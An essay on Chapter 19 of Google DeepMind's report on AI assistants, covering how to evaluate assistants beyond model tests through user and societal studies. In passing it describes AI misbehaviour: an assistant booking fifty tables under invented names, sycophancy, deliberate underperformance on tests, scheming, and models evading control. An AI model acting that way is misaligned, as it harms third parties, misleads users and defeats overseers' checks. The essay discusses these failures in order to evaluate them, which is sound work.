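# Sociotechnical evaluation of AI assistants in Google DeepMind's "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants"

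## Why does the report say that testing the model is not enough?

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, by Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and colleagues, is a report of about 200 pages on the ethical and social questions that AI assistants raise. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, published it on 19 April 2024. Most of its 57 authors worked at Google, and the rest came mainly from universities, including Oxford, Edinburgh and Delft. The report defines an AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in line with the user's expectations. In one example, a user asks for a dinner reservation, and the assistant asks about cuisine and time, checks the calendar, searches the web, proposes a few restaurants and fills in the booking form.

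Most chapters of the report cover a single concern, such as manipulation, privacy, misinformation or the effect on jobs. Chapter 19, whose first author is Laura Weidinger, covers how to find out whether a given assistant causes these problems. Its central claim is that developers mostly test the model, meaning the trained program that produces the assistant's words and actions, and that such tests are not enough to tell. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) had argued this at greater length six months earlier in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*.

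Both texts use "evaluation" to mean assessing an AI system's capabilities, robustness or impact against a goal or a risk. Capabilities are what the system can do and for whom, including whether it works equally well in different languages. Robustness is whether it still behaves acceptably in unfamiliar situations. Impact covers its effects on people, including those who never use it, and on the economy, institutions and the natural environment.

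Gabriel and colleagues describe two uses of evaluation. It guides development, since developers repeatedly test a system and adjust it to score better, which they call hill climbing. It also informs decisions, such as whether to release a system, stop work on it, or, for a regulator, accept it for a particular use. These uses conflict because a good score on a test means less once developers aim at it (a tendency known as Goodhart's law). Weidinger and colleagues therefore want developers not to see the tests that support a claim of safety.

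A sociotechnical approach treats the technology, the people who use it and the institutions around it as one system. On this view, both humans and machines are needed for an AI system to work as intended, and how they interact determines whether a risk turns into harm.

### From outputs to harm

Evaluators test a model by scoring its responses to prompts or inspecting its training data. Output scores are only a proxy for harm, because nobody relies on the responses during testing. Harm occurs later, when people use the model. For example, a patient may follow bad advice, or the public may stop trusting the news.

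Model tests are an unreliable proxy for harm because the same output can do harm in one setting and none in another. Weidinger and colleagues compare an application that gives people access to news with one that helps them with creative work. Both might run on the same model and make factual errors at the same rate. News readers are likely to take the errors for facts, while a novelist may not mind them. Nobody can judge from the error rate which application is safe enough to release, because the difference lies in who is using the system, what for, and what they expect of it. Tests of the model and its parts leave those things out, so a developer cannot establish that an assistant is safe by running more of them.

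Weidinger and colleagues call capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient". They propose keeping all the existing tests and adding studies of users and of wider social effects.

Two computer scientists outside Google, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reached a similar view at about the same time by considering misuse. *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) uses the example of phishing, in which a fraudster's email lures the reader to a harmful link or attachment. The email may contain only an ordinary request to open an attached file before an urgent deadline. The harmful content is in the attachment, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. A developer could ensure that a model never writes a phishing email only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. For example, it makes sense to build a refusal into the model for sexual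 images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or the setting around it, and that blanket statements either way don't help. He is surely right, but his point is about where to put a safeguard, while Chapter 19 is about what a developer has to measure before calling an assistant safe. One can accept his advice and still think that testing the model doesn't settle whether the assistant is safe.

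### The debt to safety engineering

Weidinger and colleagues take their principle from system safety, an approach to engineering for which they rely mainly on Nancy Leveson. By their account, older safety methods came from industries that handled hazardous materials under tight constraints. Engineers assessed how each component or step could fail, then added up these assessments to judge the whole system. This works less well when software and people interact freely.

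Gabriel and colleagues describe one method from each tradition in their chapter on safety. In failure mode and effects analysis, an engineer lists the ways each component could fail and rates every failure for severity, likelihood and the chance of detecting it. The engineer combines these ratings into a priority number that shows which failure to deal with first. In system theoretic process analysis, an analyst models the feedback loops that link the parts to one another and to the people and organisations around them, then looks for control actions that would be unsafe. The difference matters because a system can do damage while every part of it works. In *The ethics of advanced AI assistants*, the post that announced the report, Gabriel and Manzini (2024) imagine thousands of assistants trying to book the same service at once and crashing it. Each assistant has done what its user asked,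 and a test of any one of them would find no fault.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), who specialize in safety engineering, draw the same contrast between their field and work on AI models in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. They note that engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car means particular roads, speed limits and weather, whereas work on the most advanced AI models typically deals with dangers that are not tied to a particular application, such as a model's ability to evade human control or to explain how to make a bomb.

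Leveson's work gives evaluators a good reason to look beyond the model, but no procedure they can simply apply to an assistant. The main obstacle, according to the report's safety chapter, is that established methods for software assume a control structure that people wrote out explicitly. A large model learns its control structure in training and stores it in numerical weights that nobody can readily interpret. The chapter also cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, by Rismani and colleagues, which found that both of the methods above could help in principle but left it unclear whether anyone was using them.

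### What is different about assistants

All of this would apply to any AI system that people use. It is more pressing for assistants, for reasons Gabriel and colleagues give mostly in their chapter on relationships between users and assistants.

An exchange with a search engine ends once the answer appears, but an assistant can remember earlier conversations and keep interacting with a user for months. People usually come to trust one another through this kind of repeated contact. Tests that score single answers cannot detect effects that take months to develop. Personalisation makes testing even harder. Language models tend to repeat a user's preferred opinion back to them, which researchers call sycophancy. One flattering reply is trivial, but a companion that never disagrees may leave its user less willing to question their own assumptions, or less patient with other people. Evaluators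 have to study users to find out whether this happens, because the replies alone cannot show it.

In a 2024 interview with Justin Hendrix, published as *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*, Iason Gabriel said that users of the companion app Replika can form profound bonds with it, and that preliminary evidence suggested this "isn't necessarily harmful". A transcript of affectionate messages looks much the same whether the user is doing well or badly.

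Assistants also take actions that affect third parties. In the same interview, the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who also co-wrote the report, described a user asking for a quiet restaurant for an anniversary dinner. The assistant makes the reservation, then books the surrounding tables under fifty invented names. A developer who thought to look for this might catch it in a simulation. But the assistant would get full marks on a test that scored only whether the user got a quiet table, because the harm is to the restaurant and the other people who wanted to eat there.

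Assistants also have a wide range of uses. An AI tutor for children may need safeguards that an assistant for adult art projects does not. Users of a general-purpose assistant switch between such uses, so an evaluator doesn't know which standard to apply.

### What if the model lacks the dangerous capability?

A good objection is that testing the model is enough if a developer can show that the model is unable to do the dangerous thing. It then doesn't matter who uses the model or where, and a study of users would be a waste of money. People who work on AI safety call this an inability argument. They use it in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to operate in a given setting.

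*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sets out what a developer needs to argue that an AI system is unable to cause an unacceptable outcome. A red team (people who play the attacker) identifies the strategies by which users or the AI itself could cause such an outcome. It then designs proxy tasks that a system would have to be able to do to carry out those strategies. The system must fail these tasks even after further training meant to help it succeed, and that training must be good enough to bring out any ability the system has. The developer must also show that the system will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, and that the red team is about as inventive as the people and machines it stands in for. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that further tests still have strategic value even when all of this holds, for example in showing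 whether a model's refusals will hold up as its abilities grow. It therefore rejects the view that testing can stop at that point, though it describes that view as appealing.

The reply succeeds for some risks of misuse, because an ability that a model lacks cannot cause harm in any context. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) are generally sceptical of safety claims that rest on evaluations. But in *Declare and Justify* they think the assumptions behind an argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability may be justifiable when the danger is a malicious person. Evaluators can bring in experts who know what such a person would try, and can give themselves fuller access to the model than the public will have. Barnett and Thiergart are much less hopeful about AI systems that act on their own, which might find a route to harm that no human thought of, or deliberately do badly on the test.

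Even for misuse, the argument suits only hard and unusual tasks, and phishing is neither. It may also stop working as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) accepts inability arguments as a starting point but expects systems to cross the danger thresholds eventually if progress continues, after which developers will have to argue from safeguards instead. The evidence of inability can also be weak. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities needed for scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). The review objects that the company relied almost entirely on behavioural tests without arguing that they were enough, whereas safety engineers would combine testing with formal analysis, operating experience and independent assessment. User studies would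 not have fixed this, because the fault was in the evidence about the model.

The reply fails completely for dependence and misplaced trust. An inability argument needs some capability whose absence would rule the harm out. For emotional dependence, the relevant capabilities are fluent conversation, a good memory and an agreeable manner, and an assistant without them would hardly be worth using. The proxy task would be something like "hold a pleasant conversation every day for a month", and developers want their assistants to pass it. Tests of the model can still give a warning. For instance, evaluators can count how often it claims to have preferences or a family history, which Gabriel and colleagues mention as an early sign that users may come to treat it as a person. Finding out how many users actually do so, and whether they are worse off for it, requires studying the users.

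### What evaluation still misses

If an assistant's safety depends on the context in which it is used, and that context isn't fixed, then nobody can ever finish evaluating it. Gabriel and colleagues largely accept this conclusion. They write that evaluators usually test the use that developers intended, but people will become attached to an assistant designed for office tasks, or try to get its help with crimes.

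A partial remedy is to invent plausible uses and test those. Evaluators map "critical user journeys", the steps a person might take with a product to reach a goal, and begin with high-risk ones, such as seeking medical or legal advice. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it depends on somebody imagining the right journeys. Weidinger and colleagues say it cannot replace evaluating what people actually do.

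Other gaps would remain even with unlimited money. Nobody has foreseen every kind of failure, and evaluators' own biases affect what they look for. Evaluators should also leave some things unmeasured. To learn whether an assistant is good for its users, a researcher would want to know a lot about their moods and private lives, which many users would rather not share. Studies that set out to include a neglected group ask its members for time and labour, and for some communities inclusion amounts to surveillance. Sorting people by ethnicity or gender identity can also make fluid categories more rigid.

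For problems that evaluation misses, the report recommends public logs of accidents, ways for people who are harmed to seek redress, and systems that developers can patch or partly retire. Weidinger and colleagues add that companies need internal processes for delaying a release, or for suspending a system already in use until they have resolved the concern.

These measures work best for sudden, visible failures, such as a dangerous recipe or a leaked address, which are easy to record in an incident log. A user who has slowly stopped seeing friends may never report it, and may not blame the assistant. Gabriel and colleagues also warn in their concluding chapter that people who have come to depend on an assistant can suffer emotional or material harm when it becomes unavailable. A developer can retire a system with little harm while few people rely on it, but at that stage evaluators have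 had little chance to learn how relying on it affects people.

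## How does the three-layer framework turn a risk into a measurement?

Evaluators have to decide what to count before they can find out how an assistant affects people. Chapter 19 takes most of its method for this from the October 2023 paper, which eight of the chapter's ten authors co-wrote. Weidinger and colleagues sort evaluations into three layers by what the evaluator examines. The capability layer covers the AI system and its parts in isolation. The human-interaction layer covers what happens to people when they use the system, and the systemic-impact layer covers effects on society, institutions, the economy or the environment.

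The paper covers generative AI of every kind, including systems that produce images and audio, and focuses mostly on harm. The chapter applies the same layers to assistants and adds benefits. Gabriel and colleagues let evaluators start from a goal as well as a risk. One such goal is improving users' well-being, which evaluators can measure, for example, by asking people how happy they feel after using the assistant, then asking again over time. Adding benefits changes the framework less than it might seem, because the paper already covered whether systems work well for their users, and the chapter still defines its two outer layers as measuring "risks of harm".

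### Choosing what to count

An evaluation has four steps. First, evaluators choose a target, such as bias. Second, they operationalise it, which means defining it as something they can observe, such as how often an image generator draws a woman when asked for a nurse. Third, they measure it. Finally, they judge whether the result is good enough.

The second step is the hardest, because no single test can directly measure something like bias or misinformation. Weidinger and colleagues mention a test that measured harmful stereotyping by how strongly a model associated certain pairs of words. One pair was "Norwegian" and "salmon", a harmless association. The test lacked validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure and its results carry over to real use. To guard against this, evaluators can base a metric on research into the harm, document what the metric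 leaves out, and compare its results with other tests of the same harm.

Every step also involves a value judgement. Someone decides that bias is worth testing. Measuring it through gender and occupation leaves out religion, age and disability. The person who designs the score decides whether flagging a harmless answer is as bad as missing a harmful one, and the person who reads it decides how many failures are too many. Weidinger and colleagues want such thresholds to come from a legitimate source, such as an expert group, a democratic institution or a deliberation that includes the people affected.

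These choices tend to persist. Researchers wrote two sets of test sentences, Winogender and Winobias, for the narrow task of working out whom a pronoun such as "she" refers to. Developers then adopted them as general measures of bias in text, and later tests of image generators also looked at gender and occupation. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) propose deciding what a concept means separately from how to measure it, which would let people without technical training join the debate about what counts as bias.

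### Testing the system itself

Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as a case study for all three layers. At the capability layer, the obvious measure is factuality, or how often the system's statements are true. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, can check statements against Wikipedia or ask questions that people often get wrong. Human annotators can apply more judgement. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. DW, a participating German broadcaster, reports in its own *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that the assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of cases. DW's director general, Barbara Massing, warned that people may eventually not know what to believe. She may be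 right, but the ratings don't measure whether any reader believed a wrong answer.

Factuality also doesn't reliably predict which outputs will mislead people. A video of a cat scuba diving is false but won't mislead anyone. The case study therefore also assesses how credible an output is and how relevant it is to society, since a fake video of police brutality matters more just before an election. Both qualities are hard to assess automatically. Standard scores for how closely generated images resemble real ones correlate poorly with people's impressions, and judging what is newsworthy requires a journalist or fact-checker with local knowledge.

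Each method at this layer has weaknesses. Annotation is slow and expensive, and it can expose workers to disturbing material. Annotators rarely resemble the wider public, and merging their labels into a single label hides disagreement. Benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, so developers can run them throughout training, but they are often narrower than their names suggest. Adversarial testing, in which people or other models try to provoke harmful outputs, can reveal failures that no benchmark covers. However, it depends on what the testers think to try, and the public usually finds more failures after release.

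Later research supports the worry about benchmarks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% came with any evidence of validity. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models similarly. Benchmarks for reasoning or knowledge mostly produced similar rankings, but those for bias or for refusing harmful requests often did not.

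Their most worrying case is BBQ, a benchmark for bias. One item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly, and models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning than to those on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that companies report for a new model. Desai and colleagues point out that safety benchmarks can agree weakly without being badly built, since a concept like bias may have several distinct parts. That is a fair defence of the benchmarks, but it doesn't excuse a company for reporting one of them as if it covered bias in general.

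### Giving models psychological tests

Some researchers give models tests that psychologists designed for humans or animals, for instance to see whether a model can work out what someone believes. Both the paper and the chapter give reasons to doubt that the results mean much. The tests rest on assumptions about bodies, memory and learning that may not hold for a model, and the model's training data may include the questions and answers.

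Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They compared the scores with how the models behaved in ordinary tasks, such as writing reference letters for men and women or recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white house-hunters. Such scores have some connection with behaviour in humans, but in the models the connection was weak at best. For sexism and racism, the models that behaved worst tended to get the best scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but filled women's letters with phrases like "warm and generous". One possible reason is that a blunt statement about women triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not.

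The study used only one task for each trait, and counting stereotyped words in letters is a debatable measure of sexism. The results show that these questionnaires predict behaviour badly, but others might do better. *MindShift* (2025) reports that recent small models can give reliable and valid results with suitable methods, but that researchers have to check each test individually. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) goes further and calls for tests built for AI from the start. For now, anyone who reports such a score should have to show that it predicts behaviour. A reassuring sexism score for a model that writes sexist letters is worse than no score, because a developer might rely on it.

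### Studying the people who use it

At the human-interaction layer, evaluators studying misinformation measure whether people are deceived and whether their beliefs change. This requires human participants. Researchers have proposed simulating participants with AI, but Weidinger and colleagues considered the methods too immature for decisions about safety.

Behavioural experiments are the best way to isolate a cause. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted plausible falsehoods in an assistant's replies while participants worked on three tasks, then checked the finished work for them. Other experiments record people's views before and after they read AI-generated text. Such studies are expensive and usually small, so they can miss effects that are slight for each person but large across a population. Participants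 also tend to be educated people from rich democracies.

User research examines a particular product through methods such as interviewing users, asking them to think aloud while they work, or comparing two versions of a feature. The findings often don't apply to other assistants, and companies have mostly done this research to improve products and seldom published it. Passive monitoring means observing how people use a system that is already running. For example, researchers followed people who learned the board game Go from an AI teacher and found that their skill and style of play changed after the lessons. Monitoring captures real use, but without an experiment it rarely shows what caused a change.

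Evaluators also have to be careful about which ratio they report. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the share of wrong answers among those users judged correct. This differs from the share of wrong answers that users believe. An assistant that rarely errs will have low false trust by this definition, even if its users believe every error.

Both figures depend on more than the assistant itself. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), some assistants had instructions to mislead people about science questions. Participants who got outside feedback became more wary, but after four errors in a row the assistant still persuaded them 61% of the time. The interface also matters. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people were worse at catching wrong answers when a language model supplied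 the supporting information than when they had a PDF and no automated help. A developer who changes how an assistant displays its sources may therefore need to measure belief again, even if the model is the same.

### Measuring effects on society

At the systemic-impact layer, evaluators can survey public trust in the media over time, or estimate how much false synthetic content people come across. Researchers have used nationally representative records of what Americans read and watch to estimate how much of it was fake news. Weidinger and colleagues suggest extending this method to AI-generated content.

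One method is a pilot or staged release, in which a hospital or company adopts the system while researchers monitor it closely. Such studies can be realistic, but they require releasing the system to somebody. The results of a small pilot also may not hold once the system is widely used. For example, workers who get an assistant may win business from competitors, then lose that advantage once everyone has one.

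Impact assessments can begin before release, with questions about likely harms, or track indicators such as employment afterwards. Many other things affect employment, so it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed. It can help to compare places with more and less access to the AI, as one study of ChatGPT did using activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. However, such studies can only measure harm after it has happened, which is too late to prevent it.

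Forecasts and simulations are available earlier but depend heavily on their assumptions. For example, economists can compare a model's abilities with the tasks in a job, but they can't tell from the overlap alone whether the worker will become more productive or lose the job.

### Overlapping layers and the price of realism

Evaluators don't have to work through the layers in order. Before an assistant exists, psychologists can study why people believe fluent text, and economists can study how earlier technologies affected jobs. Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, also describe the differences between the layers as a matter of degree. A single session of adversarial testing can show whether a model will produce something dangerous, which belongs to the capability layer, and how much effort a malicious user needs, which belongs to the interaction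 layer. Society also influences the model, since annotators' opinions shape the data that developers use to adjust it.

Budgets limit which evaluations researchers can run. Weidinger and colleagues describe a "realism trade-off" between the cost of an evaluation and the accuracy and validity of its results. An automated benchmark is cheap enough to run repeatedly. Observing an assistant's use in one hospital for months comes much closer to real life, but it costs far more and the findings may not apply to other hospitals. Experiments involve a similar trade-off, because the controls that let a researcher identify a cause also make the setting less like ordinary use.

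The paper's remedy is to mix methods. Developers will still use the cheap tests most often, so those tests will shape the model most, although they are the least able to capture complex harms. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji et al., 2025) adds that metrics must apply to real-world performance and that researchers must keep refining them. An expensive user study can help by showing which cheap tests predict what happens to users.

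### A worked example with invented numbers

In an invented example, assistant A gives 1 million answers, 2% of them wrong, and its users believe 80% of the errors. Assistant B gives 10 million answers, 5% of them wrong, but its users believe only 20% of the errors, perhaps because B indicates when an answer is uncertain.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per 1,000 (capability) | 20 | 50 | A |
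| False beliefs per 1,000 answers (human interaction) | 16 | 10 | B |
| False beliefs in total (systemic impact) | 16,000 | 100,000 | A |

The ranking of A and B reverses at each layer. Somebody choosing an assistant for their own use should look at the middle row and pick B. B produces more false beliefs in total only because people use it ten times as much, so a regulator comparing totals might wrongly see it as the bigger problem. If B's users all switched to A, their 10 million answers would produce 160,000 false beliefs instead of 100,000.

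Most importantly, the sum omits what people would have believed without the assistant. Suppose they would have looked elsewhere and come away with 15 false beliefs per 1,000 questions. Then A has added 1,000 false beliefs and B has prevented 50,000. Counting errors can't provide that rate, so researchers need to estimate it from a comparison group that doesn't use the assistant.

Assistants can also correct people's false beliefs, but this effect would not appear in the table. In one experiment with 903 participants in *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories compared with a control group. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a participant who thought a real news item about an election in Kyrgyzstan was fake, then became certain it was real after an AI explained the country's politics.

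The table also leaves out true answers that users reject. B's users are sceptical, and if they dismiss one in ten of its 950 correct answers, they lose 95 true answers per 1,000 while avoiding 40 false ones. In the table, a wrong film date also counts the same as a wrong dose of medicine, regardless of how long the user believes it or how many people they tell. Public trust needs a separate measurement, because people who notice many errors may stop trusting accurate news too, even if they never believed any of the errors.

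## Which evaluations were missing, and who should supply them?

Filling in a table like that requires studies of users, and few were available in 2023. Weidinger and colleagues showed this in an October 2023 paper by surveying and counting existing safety evaluations. Their survey is the main evidence for Chapter 19's criticism that evaluators concentrate on the model.

### The 2023 survey

The authors and their reviewers listed every evaluation they knew of up to 10 October 2023. Each entry had to be either a set of inputs with a metric or the application of a method, such as a user study, and there had to be published results from using it on a generative AI system. The team then labelled each entry by layer, type of output assessed (text, images, audio, video or a mixture) and area of harm. The six areas of harm were representation and toxicity, misinformation, information and safety (such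 as leaks of private data), malicious use, human autonomy and integrity (which includes manipulation and overreliance), and socioeconomic and environmental harm.

According to a Google DeepMind blog post (2023), 85.6% of the evaluations were at the capability layer, 9.1% concerned human interaction, and 5.3% concerned systemic impact. Weidinger and colleagues call this imbalance the context gap and attribute it partly to the announcements of large new models, in which developers mostly report capability tests.

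They also found that several areas of harm had few evaluations or none. The shortage was worst for information and safety, for autonomy and integrity, and for socioeconomic and environmental harm. Representation harms had the most evaluations, but their coverage was narrow. Of the 83 evaluations, 60 covered only text, and 17% looked at the link between gender and occupation. Several benchmarks for discrimination considered only binary gender or skin colour.

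The last gap concerned media other than text. About 75% of all evaluations assessed text, four assessed audio and none assessed video. Evaluating text alone misses some harms. For example, the caption "these smell bad" is harmless under a photo of a skunk but abusive under a photo of a group of people. Speech recognition is known to work worse for some dialects, and generated speech may well have the same fault, but no evaluation tested for it. Evaluators can run text tests on transcripts of speech, but transcripts lose sarcasm and can't show that a voice imitates a real person.

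### What a count can show

Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, expanded the survey to more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023. They searched more systematically, using academic databases, policy organisations' websites, the documentation of major models, citations and submissions through an online form. They found the same three gaps, with still only four evaluations of audio and none of video. Studies of users and society remained rare overall, but were more common for human autonomy and for socioeconomic and environmental harm. This makes sense because scoring a chatbot's answers reveals little about effects such as job losses. Where outputs were easy to score, evaluators mostly assessed only the outputs.

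The second survey added malicious use to the list of neglected areas and removed information and safety. The field can't have changed that much in two months, so the difference probably comes from the wider search, and the ranking of areas deserves little weight. Rauh and colleagues also searched only in English and did not check the quality of what they included.

The 9.1% figure is a poor guide to how much anyone knows about users. The survey counts each entry once, whether it is a benchmark that hundreds of developers can reuse or a field study in one hospital. It would also miss much of companies' user research, which they seldom publish. A count cannot show what the right share would be either, since one good study of emotional dependence might be more useful than forty toxicity benchmarks.

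Weidinger and colleagues accept that a large number of evaluations doesn't prove that an area is well covered, but they argue that having none is clear evidence of a gap. In late 2023, for example, there was no existing test for harm in generated video, so a developer who wanted one would have had to create it.

### What was missing for assistants

In Chapter 19, Gabriel and colleagues ask whether anyone has a workable way to evaluate the concerns raised in the report's other chapters. They include no count of their own.

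Some methods existed for evaluating trust and anthropomorphism (treating the assistant as if it were a person), such as experiments on what makes people see an AI system as trustworthy, but developers didn't routinely use them on assistants. Adequate evaluations of manipulation and of inappropriate relationships between users and assistants were scarce or didn't exist. Well-being was somewhere in between, since evaluators could survey users but would have to continue for long enough to see trust and attachment develop. "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" therefore recommends long-running studies of how human-like features affect users, and research into which people are most susceptible.

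Researchers could already measure how far an AI changes people's opinions, but they had no adequate test for manipulation. Gabriel and colleagues describe manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's deliberation, in a way that isn't transparent, for the benefit of the AI, its developers or somebody else. If one user is swayed by a good argument and another is swayed just as far because the assistant played on a fear of being left out, both get the same score. To tell the two cases apart, an evaluator would have to find out how each change came about and who gained from it. Before anyone could test for inappropriate relationships with an AI, people would have to agree on what is appropriate, and many would see nothing wrong with talking to a companion app every evening.

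The report's executive summary and recommendations also call for evaluating multi-agent effects, which arise when many assistants interact. Besides crashing a booking service, as in Gabriel and Manzini's example, assistants might use credible threats to push others into bad deals, or react to one another in a loop that ends in something like a stock market flash crash.

Chapter 19 has no layer or method for testing assistants together. One could stretch the systemic layer to cover this, since the 2023 paper lists simulation among that layer's methods, but the chapter doesn't discuss how to set up such a test, how many assistants to use, or whose to include. If a problem arises when one company's assistants interact with another's, neither company can find it by testing only its own product, and the chapter doesn't assign that testing to anyone else.

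### Who should do the work

Both texts assign each kind of evaluation to those best placed to do it. Model developers have the main responsibility for capability tests, because they know the system best and control how it is built. Product developers, who turn a model into something people can use, should study how people interact with it. Governments, civic groups and other third parties are often best placed to assess systemic impact, because they have specialist knowledge of finance, public health or the environment. Governments also have a duty to consider public safety over the long term.

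Gabriel and colleagues give the example of a cloud company that offers another firm a model for answering students' questions. The cloud company should test the model and check that it suits this use, given how people are likely to use it. The firm then has to make sure the finished assistant works and is safe for students.

This division is reasonable when different companies build the model and the product, but often one company does both, and both texts acknowledge that this is increasingly common. Responsibility for two of the three layers then falls mainly on a company that wants to sell the assistant. The public bodies responsible for the third layer don't hold the records of how people use the assistant; the product developer does. A regulator can survey the public, but it can't see how many users talk to an assistant for four hours a day unless the company shares its data. Both texts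 add that everyone shares some responsibility for every layer, which is probably true but makes it easy for each party to wait for another to act.

Another reason companies neglect studies of users is the resources they require. According to Gabriel and colleagues, these include time, participants, a working interface, people who can design experiments, and an internal process for reviewing the ethics of the research. Some of these are rare in organisations that build assistants. They propose widening the remit of user-testing teams. Most companies with a consumer product already have such a team, with the right skills and equipment, and it could study trust or attachment as well as ease of use. Rauh and colleagues point out that researchers in human-computer interaction and the social sciences already have suitable methods, and suggest that companies hire from those fields, fund outside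 work and form partnerships.

The user-testing proposal deals well with cost but less well with motive. User testers mostly help a company make its product easier and more pleasant to use. But the feature people enjoy most may be the one that makes them dependent, and the testers would have to tell their colleagues so. Weidinger and colleagues want safety evaluations to come from well-staffed teams that are distinct from the developers, and the results to reach decision-makers in time to matter. A user-testing team that reports to the product's manager hardly fits that description. A company could have the team report to someone else, but Chapter 19 doesn't discuss this.

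### Hidden tests and early tests

Goodhart's law is the reason for hiding some tests from developers. A developer who runs the same benchmark every week will keep the changes that raise the score, but can't tell from the score which changes make the system safer and which only make it better at that benchmark. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the same test both to improve a system and to vouch for it.

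*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind applied this to Gemini, its main family of models. The teams building the model could run "development evaluations" as often as they liked. "Assurance evaluations" used prompts that those teams couldn't see, covered the most critical kinds of harm, and came before the company decided whether to release the model. Hiding the prompts also kept them out of the training data, where a model might have learned the answers.

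The arrangement stops a team from training to the test, but the company can still decide that a mediocre result is good enough, because the panel that reviews this work, the Responsibility and Safety Council, consists of senior Google DeepMind staff. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from judging whether a hidden test is any good. Weidinger and colleagues propose that independent bodies hold such tests, show that they have checked the tests' validity, and keep them up to date.

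Goodhart's law also applies to studies of users. If a developer made users' reported happiness its target, flattery would be an easy way to raise it.

Timing is a separate problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma. People can easily change a new technology but know little about its effects, and by the time they understand those effects, the technology is much harder to change. Someone who inspects the training data before training begins can keep unsuitable material out, but can only guess how the finished system will affect its users. A researcher who studies those users a year after release can measure the effects, but by then the product is already on the market. Developers can update software after release, which eases the dilemma somewhat, but Weidinger and colleagues cite Nancy Leveson's observation that the cost of fixing a hazard tends to rise exponentially over a system's life.

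They sensibly advise evaluating at several points, including after release. But the dilemma is most severe for the studies Chapter 19 emphasizes most, because researchers can only learn how people get on with a particular assistant by giving it to them. Google DeepMind partly addresses this by releasing products gradually, starting with trusted testers, and by running tests for particular countries or languages before entering new markets.

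### What developers test and publish

The teams evaluating Gemini often used methods that assess the model's behaviour, mainly fixed benchmarks with automatic scoring, even though Weidinger was a lead author of both the Gemini account and the three-layer framework. One benchmark was BBQ, the bias test on which models' rankings later turned out to resemble their rankings on reasoning. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues say that Google DeepMind was expanding its methods to include experiments with people, and that several leading laboratories had run some. The Gemini account deals mostly with the underlying model, and other teams tested the products built on it.

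More recently, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, mostly from third parties, for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025). They scored each from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A score of 1 meant a vague mention, and 3 meant enough detail for a reader to understand the evaluation and put it in context.

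Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. The comparison probably overstates the third parties' advantage, because Reuel and colleagues found the third-party evaluations by searching for these topics but counted a developer's report even if it ignored a topic completely. They also scored how detailed an evaluation was, not whether it was sound. Still, 0.77 is low. Google had the highest average of the 16 developers in a sample that the study reports in full, and it scored only 1.30.

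Reporting had also declined. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release, and Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Average scores for bias reporting fluctuated because different companies release models in different quarters. The average was 0.32 for models released in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 for those released in the third.

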